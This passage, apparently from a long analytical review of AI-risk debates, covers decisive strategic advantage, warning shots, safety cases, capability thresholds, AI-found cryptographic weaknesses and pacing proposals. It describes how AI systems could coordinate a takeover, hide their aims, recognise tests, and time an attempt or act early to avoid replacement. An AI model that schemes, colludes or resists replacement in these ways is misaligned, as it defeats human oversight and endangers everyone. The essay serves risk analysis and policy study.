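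Jedlička is right that a smooth slide with no opposition is unlikely. His charge that the accounts lack mechanisms is only partly fair, because Kulveit and colleagues do give one, competition, and explain how it works in each part of society. Resistance would also have to succeed to preserve human influence, and Jedlička notes that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived. He expects AI to create its own defenders, people whose jobs and investments depend on its growth. In Kokotajlo's example, such a bloc makes a slowdown politically impossible. Jedlička's own list of mechanisms includes lock-in, where a choice becomes hard to undo once enough people have built on it.

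Kulveit and colleagues point out that a country that reverses course and limits AI loses some of its benefits, which gives companies a reason to evade the limits and leaves the country poorer than rivals without them. If most countries have to act together, resistance by some of them is less reassuring. Jedlička concedes that societies' past success in escaping technological traps may reflect survivorship bias, since societies that failed to escape would not have survived to be studied. He accepts that people could still lose control permanently, and that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any revolt.

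### Social media as a test

Social media is a rough test of how well societies notice and correct slow harm, because billions of people adopted it over about two decades and no single disaster marked the change. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) use social media to explain why slow harm is hard to deal with.

Li and colleagues give three reasons why slow harm is easy to miss. It is hard to see, because a dangerous answer from a chatbot can be copied and inspected, while a gradual loss of confidence in one's own judgement leaves no record. It is hard to attribute, because when somebody becomes lonelier while using an AI companion, the loneliness may be an effect of the companion or the reason for using it. It is also hard to measure, because averages hide differences between people. In one study they cite, social media use was associated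 with better moods in some adolescents, worse moods in others, and little or no change in the rest. They call the resulting blind spot "trajectory neglect". Safety tests check single answers, but a long series of acceptable answers can still change a person for the worse.

By this standard, the claim that societies notice and reverse course is weak. Researchers have studied social media for years and found some of the mechanisms. For example, people whose angry posts win approval go on to post more outrage. But researchers have struggled to establish how much harm social media does and to whom, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves cite it as a case where regulators have been slow to act. If people can't agree on how large a harm is, they are unlikely to correct it quickly.

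The comparison between social media and AI has limits. Li and colleagues use social media to suggest what researchers should investigate, not to prove that repeated use of AI is harmful. Some changes in users are good, and one study found that AI companions temporarily reduced loneliness. Correcting the harms of social media has been slow, but governments can still regulate it and people can still give it up. They can do so because voters have influence over governments that need their taxes, and workers can strike against firms that need their labour. The process that Kulveit and colleagues describe would weaken that influence while people were still arguing about whether AI was doing any harm, which would make the harm harder to correct than that of social media.

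## When AI systems together could first take control

People could lose their influence without any AI system trying to take it. An older worry is that one or more systems will try when the attempt would succeed. In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that alignment has to work on the "first critical try" at running a dangerously intelligent AI, because a failure then would kill everyone. His examples of dangerous systems include one that can design microscopic machines and pay somebody over the internet to combine the ingredients, and one that can break into enough computers to build an AI smarter than itself.

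His standard for success is low. He would accept a system that could carry out a world-changing engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

Yudkowsky treats the shortage of time and the lack of second chances as separate problems, and thinks each would be a severe threat on its own. Time is short because hardware and methods spread. He guessed that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too, so one developer's restraint would only delay the danger. He thinks that if people could go back four years and try again after every failure, they would learn within a century which ideas work.

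### One try, but not a blind one

This claim is weaker than saying that nothing people learn beforehand will help, though the two are easily confused. Yudkowsky wrote in the same piece that developers can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems. Christiano, who accepts that there is a first critical try but thinks experiments can teach a lot before it, complained that Yudkowsky often shifts between the two claims. The same complaint applies to MIRI's 2025 statement that developers would meet many of the problems with "no prior experience" of solving them on weaker systems.

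The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that critical tries are common and mostly harmless. Someone who drinks from a new bottle of water would have no chance to learn from the mistake if it were poisoned. Astronauts landed on the Moon on the first attempt because engineers had already learned enough from less dangerous work. Having a single try is therefore alarming only if failure is reasonably likely. Much of the case for expecting failure with AI is that developers can't learn enough in situations where mistakes are survivable.

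### Four kinds of decisive strategic advantage

An AI system, or a group of them, has a decisive strategic advantage if it could kill or disempower all humans. Until one has this advantage, people are safe because no takeover would work, but after that they are safe only if no system or group that has it uses it. Carlsmith distinguishes four forms of this advantage.

| Form of advantage | What a disaster requires |
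| --- | --- |
| Unilateral | One system tries to take over |
| Coordination | Several systems that are able to work together all join an attempt |
| Short-term correlation | Enough systems seek power within a short period, without any joint plan |
| Long-term correlation | Enough systems seek power over a long period, without any joint plan |

People can prevent any single AI system from taking control on its own by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to stop it. This is difficult if one system starts far ahead or can quickly copy and improve itself, but Carlsmith considers it realistic if power stays widely distributed and defences keep improving.

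Much depends on what counts as one system. Carlsmith counts copies as a single agent if they share a lineage and work towards the same results in the world. A thousand hospitals and banks that use copies of one model may therefore all rely on the same agent. Copies that each cared only about their own survival would count as separate agents.

A coordination advantage is harder to prevent, because the natural defence against one powerful AI is another. A company may need a superintelligent security system to stop a superintelligent hacker, and a country may need an AI-run army to defend against its neighbour's. Each system helps keep the others from taking over alone, but together they hold most of the power that could oppose a joint takeover.

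One response is to rely less on AI agents for defence and more on human work, AI that doesn't act as an agent, and ordinary technology whose properties people can check. Another is to stop the agents from coordinating, for example by denying them private channels of communication. Carlsmith thinks preventing coordination could be an important defence against systems that are only somewhat superhuman, but doubts it would work against much more capable ones. If AI development continues without slowing, he expects some group of systems to gain a coordination advantage eventually.

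AI systems that could take control together might not do so. In many countries the army could overthrow the government if enough soldiers agreed to. People live with that partly because most soldiers are loyal and partly because plots are hard to organise. Carlsmith suggests asking how much of this security comes from loyalty, which corresponds to alignment, and whether the other protections would apply to AI. Some of those protections may be weaker for AI. Developers often make new models by further training old ones, and increasingly use AI to help, so a bad goal could spread through a whole family of models. But people are built much alike and still fail to cooperate, and models trained for different jobs may not share the same goals.

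Cutting the communication channels between AI systems is no longer enough if they have a short-term correlation advantage. A war or natural disaster could make a grab for power more promising for many systems at once. One system's visible attempt could do the same, since others might join in to share the gains, or act quickly because they expect tighter controls after people deal with the first attempt. Carlsmith regards this form as even harder to avoid. It would help if people kept the ability to run essential services when many AI systems fail in the same week.

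A long-term correlation advantage is easier to avoid because people have time to respond. If one system escapes to servers in one country and an unrelated system does the same elsewhere six months later, people may have contained the first by then. How much the extra time helps depends on how quickly they can contain each attempt. As an invented example, suppose AI systems make ten unconnected attempts a year, at random times, and people lose control if five are under way at once. If each attempt takes a month to contain, an average of 0.8 are under way, and the chance of five or more at any given moment is about 0.2%. If each takes six months, the average is five and the chance is 56%. A crisis that set off many attempts together would make things much worse.

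### What gradual adoption changes

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer a decentralised world in which many institutions each give AI a little power that they can take back. This protects well against a unilateral advantage, provided the institutions don't all use the same model. But if institutions also use AI to keep other AI in check, coordination and short-term correlation advantages can become possible sooner.

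For example, a bank might add an AI system to watch the one that trades for it. This makes the trading system less dangerous, but more of the bank's defences now consist of AI. If banks, power companies and governments all do this, AI systems could together gain a decisive advantage even though nobody gave any one of them a dangerous amount of power. No single institution could notice this, because whether AI systems have such an advantage depends on all of them at once and on what would be left to oppose them.

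It may also be impossible to say when AI systems first became able to take control together. Any attempted takeover has some probability of success, and that probability may rise with each new system without a clear point at which takeover first became possible. Getting through safely once doesn't end the danger, because later, more capable systems bring the risk again. If each of ten generations had a 95% chance of causing no disaster, the chance that none of them would cause one is only about 60%. The odds could improve if each generation helped people align the next. Still, alignment might have to hold at many different dates, none of them known in advance.

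### A few years with near-human systems

Two texts from 2025 started an argument over whether approaching this threshold gradually makes it much safer to cross: MIRI's introduction to the problem and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI. MIRI's research leadership put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments act aggressively. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control untrusted AI, put the chance of an AI takeover at about 35%.

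Shlegeris objected that MIRI had left out a period that could change the outcome. AI systems might be roughly as good as people at programming and research for several years before any become vastly superhuman. These near-human systems would make the danger more obvious, and researchers could study how misalignment arises in them and test remedies. They could also do alignment research themselves and help guard against stronger systems.

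In his review of the book, *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), Shlegeris expresses a good deal of sympathy for the claim that superintelligence would kill everyone if somebody built it with current techniques in a world like today's. But superintelligence might arrive after years of powerful AI, when researchers have much more experience of AI going wrong. To conclude that everyone will die, Yudkowsky and Soares also need to show that these differences wouldn't change the result, and Shlegeris finds almost no argument for that in the book.

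*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes a scenario with 10,000 copies of the most competent and trustworthy researchers working at ten times human speed, which would provide 100,000 years of research labour every year. At first, these systems would face a problem much like ours, aligning a system not much more capable than themselves rather than a superintelligence. Another critic guessed there was a 60% chance that AI systems would not scheme against people until somewhat after they had overtaken top experts at nearly everything. The critic gave about a 35% chance that this holds and that handing over alignment research then goes well.

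MIRI's defenders replied that people who plan to make the most of the window are too confident about what it will look like, and that the various hopes for using it would tend to fail together. One commenter on Shlegeris's review compared today's alignment research to alchemy and said his plan was like going from there to a successful first Moon landing in about three years. *Contra Collier on IABIED* adds that the book's core argument doesn't require fast progress, and that the AI in the book's fictional scenario can't improve itself much until after people have lost control. But *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence* (2025) suggests that Yudkowsky and Soares still reason as though AI will take off suddenly, despite adopting a broader view.

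Shlegeris is right that the argument should account for the window. One critic thought a three-year window would make a takeover about a third as likely, but the window might be much shorter. During the 2025 dispute, Kokotajlo thought the timeline in *AI 2027* had been a bit too aggressive and gave 2029 as his own median. By November 2026 his group, the AI Futures Project, had moved up its forecast for AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. If that is right, near-human systems might have much less time for this work than the critics expected. Running many fast copies would make up for some of the lost time, but it would not shorten experiments that take months regardless of how many researchers there are.

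### Before and after the threshold

A long window helps only if what researchers learn in it still applies once AI systems could take over. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it will. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement, they imagine testing a co-worker, Bob, for the job of national dictator by making him mock dictator of a town. Bob may behave well because the townspeople are watching and can throw him out. With an army behind him, he would have options he didn't have in the test. Cold Takes' *AI safety seems hard to measure* calls this the King Lear problem, after Shakespeare's king, who had to judge how his daughters would use power before they had it.

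Researchers could try to convince an AI system that it has a real chance to take over and see what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this test works only on systems the researchers can fool, and that telling a system it has a weapon is different from letting it build one and understand it in detail. To apply the results to a more capable system, researchers would need a theory of how AI minds change with capability, and they couldn't test that theory safely. Even a well-tested theory can fail in new conditions. Newton's physics had an enormous record of success, with only small anomalies such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit, yet it fails at speeds close to that of light.

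Yudkowsky denies that gradual progress closes this gap. He compares AI to a dragon growing up in a city, which might take ten years to mature instead of a day, or might be one of a hundred dragons with different owners. Either way, the keepers will one day face dragons that can burn the city down, and their only experience will be with less dangerous ones.

Shlegeris replied that every new situation differs from the test in some way, and that this alone doesn't make failure likely, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. He also distinguishes when AI systems start plotting against people from when they could win. If plotting starts much earlier, researchers can study it in systems too weak to succeed. If it starts much later, people will have very capable systems that aren't plotting and can help with alignment. The danger is greatest if the two happen close together,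 and Shlegeris sees no strong reason to expect that.

Yudkowsky answered with an illustration in which two dozen things change between the period when people survive their mistakes and the period when they don't. Researchers notice half of the changes in weaker systems and think to look for half of the rest, which leaves six surprises. He concluded that if these surprises make a third of the researchers' solutions fail, everyone dies. Another participant objected that two thirds of the solutions working might be enough.

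Who is right depends on whether all the solutions have to survive or only one. If six solutions each have an independent two-in-three chance of surviving, the chance that all six survive is 9%, and the chance that at least one does is 99.9%. Yudkowsky's conclusion follows if the solutions are like the parts of a rocket, all of which have to work. The objection holds if each solution is a monitor that can catch a takeover by itself, as long as the monitors don't share a weakness and somebody acts on the alarm.

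Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, expects a series of increasingly large failures before any system could take over. For no such failures to appear, systems would have to hide their aims perfectly while remaining imperfect at everything else. They might also have to hold back for years so that a later model could succeed. Barak accepts that people might see these warnings and still fail to act.

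The reply is that a patient system might do no visible harm until it was ready. In *Will there be warning shots?*, also from the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet. One participant in the dispute sketched how a steady trend could produce a sudden attempt. Suppose a system's chance of a successful takeover rises by one percentage point a day, and the system acts once it estimates the chance at 23%. It does no visible harm for 22 days. If developers can make success look five points more likely than it is, the system acts on day 18, when its real chance is 18%. The developers would then have a real attempt to study, but they would have taken an 18% risk of losing everything. A system that expects its developers to replace it soon might also act early, against poor odds, even if nobody has misled it.

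People learn little from even a clear failure if they can't find its cause. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, engineers concluded that it was probably caused by a damaged wire near a leaking coolant line. Six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the Moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with AI companies, which retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it.

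Barak's case is stronger for clumsy misbehaviour, which was common in 2026, than for concealed plotting. Shlegeris thinks it would be foolish to trust AI systems with more power just because they behaved well when they couldn't have seized it. He hopes that before they can seize power, there will be good evidence that they aren't working against people. Good behaviour in tests won't provide that evidence if the models can recognise the tests.

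## Replacing one date with repeated checks

If AI systems could become able to take control at any of several dates, and nobody can tell which, planning to finish alignment by a particular year makes little sense. Planners can tie the work to events instead. An airline inspects an aircraft after a set number of flying hours, however many months those take, and grounds it if something is wrong. For AI, safety work might be due when an institution gives a system a new job, when the best models pass some level of ability, or when a skill once limited to a few developers' models becomes cheap enough for almost anyone to use. These events keep happening, so the work has to be repeated.

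### Before a system gets a new job

In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people. Since the early 1990s, companies that run platforms off Britain have had to write a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that OpenAI now writes for its models.

An AI developer can argue that a system is safe because it couldn't do serious harm, because safeguards would stop it, or because it wouldn't try. If a hospital uses a system to draft letters that a doctor reads and signs, the first argument is probably enough. If the hospital wants the same system to adjust drug doses, that argument fails, because a wrong dose can kill. The hospital then needs evidence that the pumps would block a dangerous dose, or that the system reliably pursues what the doctors intend. Only the latter is evidence of alignment, so the hospital's deadline for alignment comes when the safety of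 a new job depends on it, which may never happen if the pumps are good enough.

Safety cases go out of date, because a developer who has shown that one model can't break into other companies' computers has to show it again for the next. Timing also matters, because a safety case written just before public release would have come too late for the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during internal tests. OpenAI's newer rule requires a review before staff can use a model, which is earlier than public release but still after training.

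Governments can also hold up a release. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. A company cannot waive an outside check as easily as its own. But this check is secret, so outsiders cannot tell what standard a model must meet or whether that standard is getting weaker.

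### Before a capability passes a set level

In an if-then commitment, a developer promises that if a model can do a particular dangerous thing, certain safeguards will be in place before the company goes any further. The promise sets no date, so the safeguards may be required next month if capability advances quickly, or never if it stalls.

OpenAI is handling its Astra model this way. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), the company announced in September that Astra had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. It still planned a broad release, but at first only trusted testers would have access to the model's most powerful cybersecurity abilities.

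The hard part is deciding how far below the dangerous level to put the warning level. Let r again be the pace of progress, with the old pace as 1. If a developer tests its models every g years and needs p years to build the safeguards, the warning level has to be at least

r × (g + p)

below the dangerous one. With tests every three months and nine months to build the safeguards, the gap is one year's worth of progress at the old pace, but three years' worth if progress is three times as fast. A threshold that was cautious when the company wrote it can therefore become reckless without anyone changing a word.

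A developer willing to stop at the warning level and wait for the safeguards needs a gap of only r × g, which is 0.75 years' worth even at the fastest of these speeds. Waiting gives rivals up to nine months to catch up.

### Before a capability becomes cheap

When a few developers gain a dangerous capability, other people usually can't afford it yet. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time before it becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". She would use that time to strengthen society's defences, because she doubts that anyone can delay the capability's spread for long.

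Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the first developer spends C to do something, and somebody else has a budget of B, the second party can afford it after

ln(C/B)/ln 13

years. The table compares this with a technology whose cost merely halves every year.

| Second party's budget | Wait if cost falls 13-fold a year | Wait if cost halves every year |
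| --- | --- | --- |
| A tenth of the original cost | 0.9 years | 3.3 years |
| A hundredth | 1.8 years | 6.6 years |
| A thousandth | 2.7 years | 10 years |

So a group with $100,000 could afford a capability that costs $100 million today in under three years. Epoch AI's rate is an average for benchmark scores, and the cost of a particular skill could fall much more slowly or much faster. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months, a 750-fold drop, compared with less than 50-fold at the average rate.

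The buffer also starts when the first developer gains the capability, which may be months before anyone else hears of it. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August 2026 more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for cyberattacks that use AI. The likely targets they named included hospitals and water treatment plants, the kinds of institution that take longest to change their systems.

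### The weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography is the best example so far, because somebody has to replace the vulnerable part everywhere it is used. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that its researchers had found with an AI model. One seriously weakened HAWK, a new method for digital signatures. The other worked on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use.

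More serious findings followed. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. According to VandeHei, the companies haven't broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

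These weaknesses are in the mathematics, so every organisation that relies on it has to switch to something else, whereas a software company can fix an ordinary bug with an update. The US standards agency NIST had already approved replacements because of concerns about quantum computers. These "post-quantum" methods use different mathematics, and the new findings don't affect them. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who wrote in July that there could not be a better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, since the world is already changing its codes. But HAWK was also designed to resist quantum computers, so the new methods will need repeated testing too.

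Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems in several years' time, but now aim for the first half of 2027. If they gained the ability to find these weaknesses in July 2026, and the cost of repeating the work falls at Epoch AI's average rate, a government with a tenth of their budget could repeat it around June 2027, just as the two companies plan to finish. A group with a hundredth of their budget could do so in spring 2028, and one with a thousandth in early 2029. The starting point is a guess because the companies are keeping the discovery dates secret. The calculation also assumes that nobody steals the method, though some American intelligence officials fear China will.

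Defenders have to finish before this happens because an attacker needs only one organisation that hasn't switched. For some data even that is too late. An eavesdropper can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once an attack is available. If a message has to stay secret for s years, the switch takes m years, and attackers need z years to repeat the finding, the message is safe only if

s + m < z

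A hospital that takes two years to switch, and whose records must stay private for another ten, is safe only if attackers need more than twelve years to break its old encryption. Digital signatures are less urgent. A forged signature is mostly useless once everyone has stopped accepting the old kind, so m < z is roughly enough.

The companies have restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods, which should lengthen the buffer. The warning shortens it a little, because rivals now know there is something to find. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third with similar models could too. The government asked the companies to pause this work, and it isn't clear whether all of them did. In their statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar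 discoveries. On that view, a pause would leave defenders knowing less about what they have to replace, while adversaries kept looking.

As far as anyone has disclosed, the models were doing what the researchers wanted, so better alignment would not have given hospitals more time to switch.

### What the 2026 proposals would limit

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied out the names on a public statement of that title, which 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies had signed by 28 July. About three quarters worked at Anthropic or OpenAI. The signatories included OpenAI's Pachocki and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. By December the two were disagreeing in public about how to measure the pace.

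In November Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for shared limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities a model gave to each of the n words that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n)

A model that always gives the right word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower perplexity. (Models predict fragments of words, but the idea is the same.) The logarithm of perplexity is the "loss" that developers reduce during pretraining, the first stage of training. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

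Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea a week later in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to keep building smarter AI, but with limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't propose a number for the first limit, name anyone to check it, or set a penalty for breaking it.

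In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model learns to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on a broad index of capability |
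| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the most capable of the four. It could also have made matters worse. Lorica (2026) explains in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Kaplan would rather combine a measure of the finished model's capability, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors working inside the companies would check the figures.

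Kaplan and OpenAI both want people to be able to monitor AI before it becomes much more capable. They disagree mainly about which indicator a developer should use to decide when to stop.

Even a flawed perplexity limit could give developers more time. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov looked at reasoning models that anyone can download. Among those with equally good pretraining, capability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best such models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If companies' private models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a perplexity limit could at most halve the pace of progress. A year's worth of progress would then take nearly two years. In the earlier example, a developer progressed at three times the old pace and each fix took seven months to arrive. With the limit, models would advance by 0.9 years'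 worth of progress before a fix arrived, instead of 1.75, so a lesson that stays useful for one year's worth would arrive just in time.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), who write for the AI Futures Project, support the limit with reservations in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. To show how easily a company could cheat, they give the absurd example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It would give every word containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. Real cheating would be subtler, and auditors would have to read the training code and data to catch it.

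Larsen and colleagues worry more about what happens when the limit ends. Researchers would keep discovering better pretraining methods that companies weren't allowed to use. If about half of normal progress continued under the limit, nearly six months' worth might have built up after a year. A company that lifted the limit all at once would get that progress in a single jump, which the limit was meant to prevent. They suggest restricting research on pretraining methods as well, and point out that developers could also lift the limit in stages.

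Anthropic has adopted a simpler rule. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. It also delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Fourteen days is enough to run tests, but it is far shorter than the seven months Anthropic once took to discover a failure.

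*AI 2040: Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, is far more ambitious. In Axios' *First look*, Larsen says the aim is to stretch what might otherwise happen in a single year over perhaps a decade. The United States and China would agree to a slowdown that each could verify, and AI companies would publish almost all of their research. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the plan, expects several halts before superintelligence so that researchers can reassess and perhaps restart some training runs. In the scenario, progress stops in the mid-2030s at AI that outperforms top experts, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The pause can continue indefinitely if alignment is still unsolved, so 2040 is not a deadline.

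Under the plan, computing power would keep growing during the slowdown, so if the agreement collapsed, the resulting race would be faster than the one it had prevented. Kokotajlo therefore wants any data centres built after the agreement to be destroyed if it breaks down.

Plan A removes the deadline for finishing alignment but creates one for reaching an agreement, which has to come before AI research starts to accelerate on its own. In the interview's scenario, a president faces that choice in 2028 or 2029. The AI Futures Project's November forecast would leave less time. The authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5% to 20%, and Kokotajlo gives about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. Under the plan, only 8% of Americans are still in paid work by 2036 or 2037, and people live partly on a dividend from the state. Kulveit and colleagues warn about this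 kind of dependence, so the plan could prevent an AI takeover and still leave people with little influence.

Narayanan and Kapoor's resilience programme sets no limit on capability. Its defences fall due before a capability becomes common.

| Proposal | What has to be ready | Before what |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's evolving limits | Ways to monitor models | Models pass the next limit |
| Kaplan's alternative | The same, with several measures and outside auditors | AI improves itself without human oversight |
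| Anthropic's waiting period | Whatever checks fit into 14 days | A new model helps to improve later ones |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | An agreement first, then alignment | Research takes off, then each further step towards superintelligence |
| Resilience programme | Defences throughout society | A capability becomes cheap and common |

Resilience works well for problems like the cryptographic weaknesses, if whoever finds them warns others. It helps much less if the first system with a dangerous capability uses it against people, because there would be no buffer.

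### What researchers should work on

Buck Shlegeris argues that if AI progresses gradually, companies will run into many alignment problems while their systems are still weak, and will fix them because customers don't want products that misbehave. People who work on alignment because they fear a catastrophe should therefore look for the problems that companies will miss.

After the incidents of 2026, companies mostly repaired the barriers around their models. They have much less commercial reason to study a system that behaves well because it is waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave. Outsiders can check whether a repair removed a problem or only trained the model to pass the test.

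One objection to this advice is that it could lead researchers to put off too much. Some results are worth more the earlier they come, however gradual progress is. If somebody could prove that the current way of building AI can never be made safe, governments would need that proof before companies had spent trillions of dollars on that approach. Some research also takes years no matter how many people work on it. If the dangerous period lasts ten years and the research takes eleven, researchers who start only when the danger becomes visible will finish too late.

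Good ideas also take time to spread. Mathematicians may accept a new proof within months, but geologists took decades to accept that continents move. By one account, researchers took about five years to agree that bias in machine learning was a serious problem, and still hadn't settled on reliable ways to deal with it. If institutions are slow to adopt AI, as the critics argue, they will probably be slow to adopt safety methods too. If a new safety practice spread as fast as AI has among American businesses, it would take about nine years to go from 10% of firms to 90%. Methods that developers build into the models can spread much faster, because only a few companies have to adopt them.

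But time may be worth more later, when researchers can study powerful systems directly and use them as assistants. Altman once argued on similar grounds that the safest course was to reach AGI soon but pass through the dangerous period slowly. One participant in the debate guessed that delaying six months now would take about three months from the later period, because progress would catch up afterwards. Delay would then be a mistake only if a later month is worth more than two months now. It may well be, but only if someone has already worked out which experiments to run and the AI assistants are trustworthy. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in a decade, but thinks that a huge number of fast, aligned AI researchers might do it in a few years. If he is right, the most urgent task is to align AI systems that can do this research, well before anyone tries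 to align a superintelligence.

### Checks that never end, and checks that loosen

*Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* argues that nobody will ever solve alignment, any more than a couple can solve their marriage or a central bank can solve the economy. People's goals, AI systems and the world around them all keep changing, so keeping AI aligned with those goals requires repeated checks and constant adjustment. The essay supports alignment research, but as continuing work with no final result.

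A commenter objected that if someone built a system that could manage all this adjustment well, that system would be the solution. That may be true, but people would first have to decide whether to trust it. If they couldn't reverse that decision, they would again face a single test that had to go right the first time. The comparison with marriage has a similar limit, because couples can recover from most arguments and can separate if they don't.

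A more ordinary weakness of repeated checks is that people under pressure lower their standards. Suppose a company runs ten checks, each allowing a 0.5% chance of catastrophe. The total risk is about 5%. Now suppose a rival is always close behind, and each check after the first allows one and a half times as much risk as the last. No single change looks dramatic, but the tenth check allows a 19% risk and the total reaches 45%. A company would find it harder to reinterpret a single date than to argue about each check.

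It isn't settled whether this will happen. OpenAI stopped training its strongest models in September and said this put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and Anthropic delayed its next training run even though no incident had forced it to. But both decisions were voluntary, and a company that is losing money or customers may choose differently. For this reason, OpenAI argues that shared rules are needed so that careful developers don't fall behind. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about countries, that people can build a world in which they live safely alongside AI only if a global security system keeps rival powers stable enough for that work.

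Repeated checks have an advantage over a single date because people who survive a failure can make the next check stricter, as AISI did when it tightened its tests in 2026. A company that has let its standards slip can recover in the same way, as long as people can still correct the failure that exposes the mistake.
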